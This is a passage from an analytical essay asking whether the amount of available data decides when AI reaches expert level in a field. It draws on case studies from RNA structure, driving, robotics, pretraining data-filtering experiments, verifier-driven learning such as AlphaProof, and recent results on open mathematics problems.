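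RNA comes nearer to a controlled comparison than anything else in this history. Like a protein, it is a chain that folds, and researchers have applied many of the same methods to it. AlphaFold 3 predicts both. But laboratories have solved far fewer RNA structures. Hong and colleagues report that only 3% of the archive's structures contain any RNA, and that by 2024 it held 877 distinct high-resolution RNA chains. (The 200,000 or so protein structures include many near-duplicates, so the real ratio is less extreme than those two numbers suggest.)

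They also found that in 2023 alone, experiments revealed 486 new shapes for pieces of RNA three letters long, about 6% of all those on record. For pieces of four or five letters, the number of known shapes was still growing exponentially. A program trained on the archive therefore has data on only some of the shapes RNA can take.

Predictions are also much worse. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated predictions by 65 groups for 42 RNA and DNA targets in the 2024 contest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, no prediction for a natural RNA with a previously unseen structure scored above 0.8. The top groups all relied on human experts. Accuracy generally depended on whether the archive already held a closely related structure, and after accounting for this, Kretsch and colleagues found no notable improvement over earlier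 contests.

In 2025 a public Kaggle competition in RNA structure prediction drew over 1,700 teams. On a set of ten difficult targets, its best automatic methods came close to the leading human team, with average scores of up to 0.491 against 0.507. Lee, He and colleagues (2025) report with some surprise, in *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition*, that the best strategy was to search the archive for a similar structure to use as a template, without any deep learning. The top entry used a deep-learning program for some targets and would have scored slightly higher without it. For one large RNA, programs that found the right template scored above 0.8, while the human team scored 0.373.

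The programs didn't depend entirely on templates. On an artificial RNA with no known relatives, one program scored 0.712 and the human team scored 0.495, although the teams using programs had some indirect feedback from the public leaderboard.

RNA structure may also be inherently harder to predict than protein structure. Miao and Westhof (2026), in *RNA-Puzzles in the AI era*, agree that the data are very limited compared with those for proteins. But they stress that ions and neighbouring molecules help hold RNA in shape, and that simple scoring methods miss these effects. More known structures would presumably help with this, but perhaps less than they did with proteins.

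Several programs from 2026 try to predict RNA structures with less data. Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, reports that RNAbpFlow, from Virginia Tech, got 12 of 14 structures right on a blind benchmark without large databases of related sequences, while AlphaFold 3 got 8. However, RNAbpFlow is given which letters pair with which, and that is a good part of the answer. Programs with plenty of evolutionary data also keep some advantage on larger RNAs. Zhou (2026), in *中国科研团队发布开源核糖核酸序列基础模型*, reports that another model, structRFM, learned from about 21 million RNA sequences with computer-predicted pairings, and that adding what it learned to a structure predictor improved the 3D results. CASP's organisers included new RNA targets in 2026 because methods were appearing so fast, but they concluded from the previous round and the Kaggle competition that deep learning and older approaches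 both "fail badly" without similar known structures.

The protein and RNA cases suggest that a field may need some minimum data coverage before machine learning works well. Proteins seem to have had that coverage for years before AlphaFold 2, so the amount of data doesn't explain why the breakthrough came in 2020.

### Driverless cars

Driving looks like a counterexample, because companies collected huge amounts of driving data and self-driving cars still arrived late. According to an Educating Silicon essay, Tesla had 250 million miles of data from cars with its self-driving software by December 2023, and Waymo had reported 20 million miles a few years earlier. The essay still described driving as out of reach after more than 15 years of well-funded work.

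At an average of 20 miles an hour, 250 million miles is about 1,400 years of driving. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large models. By this crude measure, driving has much less data than language. Companies also collected most of the driving data privately, whereas the data-abundance hypothesis is about public data.

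Most of those miles are also uneventful. At the human collision rates that Educating Silicon uses, 250 million miles would contain only 500 to 12,500 collisions, so ordinary driving provides few examples of the situations that a car most needs to handle well.

Driverless cars now operate in some cities. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, as *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In November 2026, however, California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo's success also depends on more than data. Goldberg notes that it combines learning with traditional engineering, and that remote human operators help the cars in unfamiliar circumstances.

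Data and ability also increase each other. Once a self-driving car works well enough to carry passengers, every trip produces more data, a process Goldberg calls a "data flywheel". Waymo has much of its current data because its cars could already drive. The correlation between data and ability across fields today could therefore easily lead someone to overestimate how much the data contributed.

### Robot hands

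Robots that handle objects, by contrast, have little training data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains that they need video paired with the commands that moved the robot's motors, and the internet contains almost none of that. Companies make this data by having people repeatedly steer robots by remote control through tasks like folding a towel. The largest collection reported by August 2025 contained about one year of data.

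Goldberg's conclusion is that, at current rates, a robot with as much data as a large language model is 100,000 years away. That is arithmetic to make a point rather than a forecast. If the total doubled every year, it would get there in about 17 years, and if it grew tenfold every year, in five. A useful robot may not need nearly so much, either. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines have sorted over 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data in four years. They work without supervision most of the time, though a few times an hour they drop a package and a person has to help. (As a founder, Goldberg has a commercial interest in the idea that narrow, working robots are the way to get data.)

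Robotics mainly lacks data on handling objects, and it has progressed faster on tasks where a good simulator can supply the data. Simulators can produce plentiful data for walking, flying and even backflips, and robots trained this way do these things well. Simulated handling of objects looks realistic but often fails on a real robot, because the result depends on tiny deformations and on friction that nobody can measure precisely. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but this doesn't fill the gap yet because researchers can't reliably recover exact finger movements from a flat picture.

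*Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, January 2026), an interview, describes the same shortage, especially for dexterous work. The case fits the strong version well, but it fits the conditional version equally well because both human data and good simulation are missing.

### The cases side by side

The table below shows how each case bears on the strong version of the claim, that the volume of data determines the order in which fields reach expert level. A case doesn't test this claim if the system hardly learned from the data, or if the volumes can't be sensibly compared.

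| Case | Data available | Expert-level performance | Likely limiting factor | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Recorded calls since the early 1990s | 2016, on telephone calls | Algorithms and computation | Doesn't test it |
| Chess | 700,000 grandmaster games | 1997 | Search and hardware | Doesn't test it |
| Translation | 1.8 trillion tokens of text by 2005; far fewer matched sentences | 2018, on Chinese–English news | Algorithms and computation | Contradicts it, if plain text counts |
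| *Jeopardy!* | 8.6 million documents | 2011 | Finding and ranking answers | Doesn't test it |
| Image recognition | About 1.5 million labelled pictures | 2014, nearly human | Labels, algorithms and computation | Supports it weakly |
| Atari games | A simulator | 2015, in 29 games | Algorithms and computation | Doesn't test it |
| Go | 160,000 amateur games | 2016 | Judging positions | Contradicts it |
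| Protein structure | Archive since 1971, with nearly 200,000 structures | 2020, for most single proteins | Algorithms | Contradicts it |
| RNA structure | 877 distinct high-resolution chains by 2024 | Not yet, without a similar known structure | Measured structures, and perhaps RNA's own complexity | Supports it |
| Driving | Hundreds of millions of miles, mostly private | By 2026, in Waymo's service areas | Rare situations | Doesn't test it, since success produced much of the data |
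| Robot handling of objects | About one year of recordings by 2025 | Not yet, for general work | Movement data and accurate simulation | Supports it |

Scarce data predicted slow progress better than abundant data predicted early expert performance. In the two clearest supporting cases, RNA and robot hands, data was scarce and progress was slow. But translation didn't reach expert level early despite plentiful text, and protein prediction succeeded with a fairly small archive.

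The number of cases in each category is weak evidence, because the cases are not a random sample. Wissner-Gross picked famous successes. Go, proteins and driving are on the list because they seemed likely to count against the argument, and RNA and robot hands because their data shortages are well known. The list also leaves out fields where people collected a great deal of data, made little or no progress and never wrote about it. Those cases would be the most useful for judging how often abundant data fail to produce expert performance.

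## What happens when the data are removed?

We can't tell from history whether data cause ability, because fields that differ in data also differ in other ways. RNA has fewer known structures than proteins, for example, but it may also be harder to predict. Data filtering experiments avoid this problem by comparing a model trained on the full dataset with one trained on the same dataset without the material on a chosen topic. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of one such experiment, explains that everything except the dataset was identical, so the team could attribute the difference in ability to the missing data.

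Researchers usually replace the removed data with other material, so that the models trained with and without it train for equally long. The number of training tokens, *D* in the Chinchilla law, stays the same, and only the content of the text changes.

Comparing fields without removing any data is much less reliable. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* reports that the protein model ESM-2 did worse on 41 sets of mutation measurements from viral proteins than on 33 sets from cellular proteins. Scarce data may explain part of this gap, since viral proteins are a tiny part of the usual training data, but the paper's title indicates that features of the measurements themselves also affect how well a model seems to predict.

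### Language models without dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. To make the filtered versions, they listed 6,178 specialist terms from papers related to biological threats and dropped every document containing at least two of them. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. For a shorter final stage, which contained extra scientific text, they tried both the same rule and a gentler one, in which a second program reviewed the flagged documents and kept some.

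Their main test, WMDP-Bio, consists of four-option questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model was never shown the options together, and the option it gave the highest probability counted as its answer.

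| Test | Full data | Strict filter | Gentler filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge, 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |

Guessing scores 25% on the first three tests. When the options were scored separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When the options were presented together, the filtered models kept roughly half of the full model's lead over guessing, perhaps because the options still contained clues.

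The last row suggests that the scores are noisy. Removing biology papers shouldn't make a model seven points better at finishing ordinary passages, so changing the mix of text, or just training the model again, can apparently move a score by several points. But O'Brien and colleagues trained four filtered versions, and all four did worse than the full model on both biology tests, so noise probably doesn't explain the fall.

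But the scores don't measure only knowledge. The team also trained the filtered models on deliberately false versions of the removed papers, which often raised the models' biology scores. Since false papers can't teach correct facts, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the training made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. They report a 33% fall in harmful capability, which is the fall in the model's lead over guessing on four-option questions. Its score fell only 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, so the lead shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Calculated the same way, the fall in O'Brien and colleagues' first test was 42% with the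 strict filter and 50% with the gentler one. The two teams used different models, filters and questions, so these figures don't show which team's filter was better. Anthropic's model also knew little about these weapons without filtering. Chen and colleagues found no significant fall in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, code or prose.

It is also hard to tell which text matters. Chen and colleagues built several programs to recognise harmful documents and tested them on artificial examples. When they added the best one as a second check, the resulting filter slightly increased the model's score on the harmful questions. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A weak result from filtering could therefore mean that the model didn't need the data, or that the filter removed the wrong data.

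Filtering may also work better for facts than for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point out that removing toxic text from training data has been less reliable at preventing toxic behaviour. Their explanation is that precise scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without any precise knowledge.

### How little text is enough?

A document filter can miss useful phrases in documents that are mostly about something else. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

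For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens was far more effective than removing medical documents. A model trained on the unfiltered data could match the token-filtered model's error on medical text with about 7,000 times less computation, and the document-filtered model's error with about 30 times less. The 7,000 figure seems to be an extrapolation, because if data grew in proportion to model size, the smallest model used only about 900 times less computation than the largest.

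Both kinds of filtering reduced scores on two sets of medical exam questions to around chance. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in other sciences or the humanities.

The gap between 30 and 7,000 suggests that a model can learn a lot from the data a filter misses. Rathi and Radford also deliberately mislabelled some tokens, and found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, got a similar result with specialist text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When they labelled only half of the training data, so that the filter missed the rest, their model predicted the filtered subjects as well as a model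 trained on all the data did after 85% of its training.

A field with a modest literature may therefore be much closer to a field with a huge one than their publication counts suggest.

### Why do larger models lose more?

In these experiments, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford found this in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues in models with 50 million to 5 billion. This may seem surprising, since larger models are generally better at learning from scarce data.

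Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, such as grammar, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models have already learned these, so more of their improvement comes from facts specific to a subject. In a smaller experiment, the team removed all the stories on certain themes, such as deadlines, from a collection of children's stories and trained a 26-million-parameter model on the rest. The model still predicted stories about deadlines as well as a model trained on the full collection did 65% of the way through training. The other stories had presumably taught it most of what it needed.

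The pattern also holds for biological AI models, whose developers sometimes leave out viruses as a precaution. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a DNA model with 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Evo 2 predicted the DNA of such viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory results. The exclusion probably weakened the model, as *The time window before biological AI spreads* concludes, but models often do worse on viral proteins anyway, and there is no version of Evo 2 trained with these viruses for comparison.

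In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) compared protein models trained with and without viral proteins. They used the ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and trained the models to predict hidden amino acids in about 50 million protein sequences. Excluding every viral protein removed only 0.88% of the sequences, and the filtered models trained for as long as those trained on all the data. The researchers also note that the developers of ESM3-open, another protein model, had excluded many viral proteins and found much worse predictions of viral mutations, with little harm elsewhere.

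One test measured the usual penalty, −log *p*, on amino acids in viral proteins that the models hadn't seen. Another compared the models' rankings of mutations by effect with laboratory measurements from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows how removing the viral proteins changed the results on viruses.

| Parameters | Change in penalty | Change in rank correlation |
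|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

At 3 billion parameters, the extra penalty means the filtered model assigned the correct amino acid a probability about 16% lower, as a geometric average, than the full model did. For mutations, the loss is statistically clear only in the two largest models.

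The filtered models still improved at predicting viral mutations as they grew, but more slowly than the full models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the full models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. Scaling up without viral data therefore produced about 36% of the normal gain on viral proteins, compared with about 99% on other proteins.

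The 36% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. But they trained for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2, and the penalty from filtering was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might have increased it.

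### What could other data replace?

In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the total increase in penalty across the virus families with enough test sequences. They made up only 18% of the viral test sequences and about 3% of the sequences that the filter removed.

The mutation results were similarly uneven:

| Virus family | Experiments | Change in rank correlation, largest model |
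|---|---|---|
| Retroviruses | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviruses and relatives, such as dengue | 3 | −0.294 |
| Influenza viruses and relatives | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae, which infect bacteria | 5 | −0.010 |

Maiwald and colleagues are confident of a loss only for retroviruses, since three experiments on flaviviruses are too few to be sure. Without the retrovirus experiments, the average loss across viral proteins would fall from 0.124 to about 0.07.

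The small loss on influenza is weak evidence that transfer from other proteins replaced the missing data, because a model can also lose little if it predicted influenza proteins poorly to begin with. The full model was much better at retroviruses than at any other viral family, giving the correct amino acid a probability of about 35%, compared with 19% for the next best. Across 30 families, those that the full model predicted better tended to lose more from filtering. ESM-2 models are also fairly poor at viral proteins compared with other protein models.

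Other results in the study are better evidence for transfer. The filtered models' gain of 0.071 had to come from non-viral proteins, because the models were trained on no others. When Maiwald and colleagues also removed the non-viral proteins that most resembled viral ones from the training data, the penalty on viruses rose by a further 0.086 at the largest model size. Those proteins had evidently made up for some of the missing viral data.

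How much transfer helped also depended on the task. In the two largest models, filtering did less harm to predictions of whether a mutation makes a viral protein unstable than to predictions of how it affects the protein's fitness. This makes sense if stability depends on physical rules that all proteins share, while fitness depends more on what a particular virus needs. Filtering also had a modest effect on predictions of which distant parts of a viral protein's chain touch, reducing precision by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model.

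Data on other viruses were a poor substitute for the removed data. When the team removed only the families that infect humans, the 650-million-parameter model lost performance mainly on those families, even though many other viral proteins remained in training. This result is relevant to proposals to restrict new data on dangerous viruses. The subject of the removed data also mattered much more than the amount. The narrow filter removed 0.11% of all sequences and raised the average viral penalty by 0.102. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences but raised the penalty only to 0.161.

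### From missing knowledge to missing capabilities

The experiments provide strong evidence for the weak version of the data-abundance hypothesis, that a model is more accurate about material it saw more often. Specific knowledge depends on specific data, and this dependence increases with model size within the range of sizes tested. The evidence is much weaker for the strong version, that data volume determines the order in which models reach expert level in different fields. Removing nearly all the data on a subject can show that a model needs some of it, but not that a model will reach expert level sooner in a field with ten times more data than another.

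The tests also measure only whether a model can answer questions, predict text or rank mutations, which is far from carrying out a dangerous project. Maiwald and colleagues say explicitly that their scores don't translate into a level of biological risk. Roland and colleagues' test is just as far from actual hacking. They removed research papers on cybersecurity but left ordinary code in the training data, and they measured only how well the model predicted text. A model that predicts security papers badly might still be able to find a flaw in a program.

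A model can also use information that was removed from its training data if it is given that information later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts. EleutherAI reports that they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant abstract. Removing data therefore limits a model less when it can search for information. Filtering the training data of an openly released model is also not a lasting barrier against someone who has the removed data.

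It is unclear whether the trend with size continues in larger models. Among the tested language models with a published size, the largest had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Rathi and Radford warn that the effect could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the related question of whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter correctly lets through. If they can, the amount of published material about a dangerous subject would be a poor guide to when models acquire the capability.

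These experiments also barely test the conditional version of the claim, that data matter until something else can supply the same training signal. None of the teams gave a filtered model extensive reinforcement learning in the subject they had removed, so the results can't show whether practice with a verifier would have made up for the missing text.

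## Can automatic checking and synthetic data take the place of human data?

The filtering experiments removed human text and gave the models nothing to practise on instead. In many fields, a developer can provide that practice by having a program check the model's attempts and then training the model on the successful ones. The main rival to the data-abundance hypothesis is that this kind of checking, rather than the supply of human examples, determines what AI learns first.

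Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), gave the rival its best-known form. According to Wei, training AI on a task is easy in proportion to how easily someone can verify the answers, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable. Two of the essay's own examples, a sudoku puzzle and a new diet, come out very differently on them:

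| Condition | Meaning | Sudoku | New diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees which answers are good | Yes | Partly |
| Fast | A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Scalable | Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many volunteers |
| Low noise | The result closely tracks the quality of the answer | Yes | No, people differ and cheat |
| Continuous reward | Answers can be ranked, not just passed or failed | Partly, by counting broken rules | Yes, by measuring health |

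Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says it would be hard for a benchmark to become popular without the first four properties in the table. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so we can't conclude from this evidence that AI learns such tasks more slowly. The rule is also hard to refute. It covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and if an easily checked task stays unsolved, a defender can say that it is impossible or needs more time.

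Quick and accurate checking isn't enough for a model to learn a task. When someone tries to guess a strong password, the login page checks each guess instantly and accurately, but a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one, so practice doesn't help. The task lacks a continuous reward. Wei notes that most benchmarks lack one too, and suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples. That works only if the model passes some of them, since otherwise the average is zero.

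### Is this a different claim?

A defender of the data-abundance hypothesis could reply that Wei's rule is the same claim in other words. Wei treats being able to verify solutions as equivalent to being able to build an environment for reinforcement learning. Such an environment produces training data for as long as someone pays for the computers, so a field with a fast verifier would count as a field with abundant data.

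This reply saves the hypothesis by changing which data it covers. The hypothesis is about public data, which a forecaster can count today. The data that a verifier makes possible don't exist until a developer produces them, and a developer could produce an almost unlimited amount in any field with a good verifier.

Where people have published little but a program can check the answers, Wei's rule predicts fast progress, while a count of public data predicts slow progress. The predictions are reversed where people have published a lot but nobody can check answers quickly. Translation is close to the second case, because no program can reliably tell a good translation from a slightly wrong one. Machine translation still reached a professional level on news articles, so a field can progress far on human examples without a strict verifier. Go and formal mathematics are better tests of whether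 a field can progress with a verifier but without human examples.

### How the loop works, and where it stalls

In each round, the developer keeps the attempts that pass the verifier and trains the model on them. The improved model then makes new attempts, often on harder problems. Some methods also train the model away from failed attempts, but these methods usually need successes for comparison.

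Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right independently with probability *q*, it completes the task with probability *q*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task | Expected successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00001% | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 60 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 282 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 1,074 |
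| 90% | 34.9% | 3,487 |

A model that starts with a 50% success rate per step gets about ten successes to train on. If that training raises the rate to 60%, the next round produces about 60 successes, and each further gain increases the number in the following round. A model that starts at 20% needs almost ten million attempts for one expected success, so it will almost certainly finish the round with nothing to train on and no improvement.

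Human examples can get the model past this point even if they aren't good enough to teach it the whole task. If they raised the success rate on each step from 20% to 50%, success on the whole task would become nearly 10,000 times more likely.

A more informative verifier can also get the loop started. If a program could confirm each step separately, the model that gets each step right 20% of the time would need five tries per step on average, or 50 for all ten steps. A score that ranks imperfect answers helps for a similar reason. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One problem was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. The system can build on any packing that is slightly tighter than the last, even if it is still far from the best possible one.

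### Go without human games

Self-play avoids the stall in Go. One side wins every game, so even two players who choose their moves at random produce some successes. The opponent also improves as fast as the learner, so the games stay close enough to learn from.

AlphaGo imitated human games before it improved through self-play, but AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and the rules. Before each move, it searched ahead using its neural network, and the network was then trained to predict the game's winner and the move that the search had ranked highest. Searching ahead produced better moves than the network did alone, so the network always had slightly stronger play to learn from.

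AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. Imitating human games therefore seems to have produced a weaker player than self-play did.

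Few fields are as easy to practise in as Go. The rules fit on a page, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly. Every game starts from the same empty board, so nobody has to supply the problems.

### AlphaProof and formal mathematics

In formal mathematics, people write proofs in a programming language so that a computer can check every step. Lean is the most widely used of these languages in recent AI research, and volunteers have built a large library of Lean proofs called Mathlib. Language models have written formal proofs for some years. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) describes an early system, GPT-f, which found 23 shorter proofs of known theorems that were accepted into the main library of another language, Metamath.

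Formal mathematics is a good test because people had written so little of it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), learned to write Lean proofs in these stages:

1. DeepMind pretrained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
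2. The model learned to imitate around 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. These came to about 5 million tokens, or 60,000 times less than the pretraining text.
3. A separate language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, usually in several versions each, which gave 80 million formal problems.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these problems. DeepMind discarded the failed attempts and trained the model on the successful ones, mixed with 10% human proofs from Mathlib.

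The translation stage was necessary because mathematics has no single starting position, like the empty Go board, from which a program can reach every area. The program instead needs a large and varied supply of problems. To train the translator, experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. Even the final version correctly translated only 60% of a sample of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, on the first try. This did little harm, since AlphaProof can usually still try to prove or refute a mistranslated problem.

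Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it leads towards a proof. AlphaProof therefore also learned to estimate how many steps remained, and used the estimate to decide which lines of argument to explore. For the hardest problems, a language model generated hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, many of them simpler. AlphaProof practised on these, and could learn from solving the easier ones before it was able to solve the original.

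At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after experts had translated them into Lean. Each solution took two to three days. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and the two systems' combined score was equivalent to a silver medal. Later provers have done better on competition problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

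AlphaProof supports the conditional version of the hypothesis. DeepMind used a great deal of computation in place of human proofs. Imitating Mathlib took about ten days on one of Google's TPU chips, while translating the problems took about 100,000 chip-days and the main reinforcement learning about 80,000. But people still supplied the mathematical text AlphaProof began with and the million problems it practised on.

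The results by subject suggest that the supply of problems mattered. The table compares how often the translator was right on a sample of 50 Olympiad problems with how often AlphaProof, at its highest computing budget, solved past Olympiad problems translated by experts.

| Subject | Translated correctly | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% | 20.3% |

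Lean checks proofs in all three subjects equally well, so Wei's rule doesn't explain why combinatorics lagged so far behind. Poor translations may have left AlphaProof with fewer useful combinatorics problems to practise on, though the translation sample was small. Combinatorics may also be harder to express in Lean and to solve.

### The solved problems of 2026

Before 2026, even lists of fairly obscure open problems shrank slowly. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them moved from "open" to "solved" over 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. Some of those had been solved years earlier but were still listed as open until then.

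In October 2026, OpenAI published a batch of results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Each result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

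Lean played a smaller part in these results than it did in AlphaProof, so they support Wei's rule less strongly than they first seem to, even though mathematics is the most checkable science. In August OpenAI had published ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model first found the arguments, people then used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it translated each argument into Lean only afterwards. Of the 372 results in October, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, so Lean can't have confirmed that the arguments for the rest were finished.

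A verifier may still have helped earlier, during training. A model can practise on problems with known numerical answers, which a program can check without Lean. But several other explanations fit equally well. The models may have benefited from the enormous amount of ordinary mathematical prose that mathematicians have published, or from reasoning skills learned in other fields. One of the October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to exclude them. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A large human literature would be useful for that kind of discovery.

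The mix of results allows a small test of Wei's rule within mathematics. A counterexample is often easier to check than a general proof, because it may need only a calculation. Yet counterexamples don't make up an unusually large share of AI's results, as they should if ease of checking strongly influenced which results it finds. In djbinder's count of the 300 most-discussed problems, they were a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They were 21% of OpenAI's 372 results. This isn't decisive, since some counterexamples need long proofs of their own, but it suggests that once checking is reasonably easy, making it even easier has little effect.

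Even a perfect verifier checks only the statement it is given. Jiang and colleagues point out that a theorem's meaning can change when it is translated into formal language, and that the altered version can still have a valid proof. A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. For example, the paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, while its main statement in Lean takes nine lines.

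### Manufactured and purchased data

Most fields have nothing like Lean. Developers therefore also generate training material without a strict verifier, or pay people to produce it.

Developers have good reason to look for substitutes for human data, because human text is finite. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and the benefit of repeating some of it. Its 90% interval ran from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and it expected developers to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models trained on about 36 trillion tokens, equal to 12% of the central estimate. Earlier Qwen models had generated trillions of those tokens as textbooks, questions with answers, and code.

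Another method is to rewrite existing text. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI compared several ways of teaching a model the same facts. After training on the original text ten times, the model answered 23.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. After training once on each of ten rewrites, it answered 28.9% correctly. Rewriting added no new facts, so the gain presumably came from seeing each fact in more than one form. This fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models store many facts they can't retrieve when the question is worded differently.

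Synthetic data weakens the link between public data and ability even for recall, because a developer can manufacture extra mentions of a fact. If a fact appears in only ten documents, the developer can have it rewritten a few hundred times so that it is no longer rare in the training data. The developer still needs at least one accurate source.

Synthetic text works best alongside human text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand language models on different mixtures. At the larger data sizes, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text.

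For skills that require action, developers build environments, which are simulated workplaces with a task and a way to score the result. For example, the model might have to return an order on a copy of a shopping website. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that it had automatically generated over 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks. The news site *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

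Developers also pay specialists to write questions, worked solutions and marking schemes. OpenAI had scientists write down 52 laboratory procedures, which it used as a test rather than as training data, but they show that developers can pay to have private know-how written down. Counts of public data leave out both purchased collections and private environments.

### Does synthetic data poison the next model?

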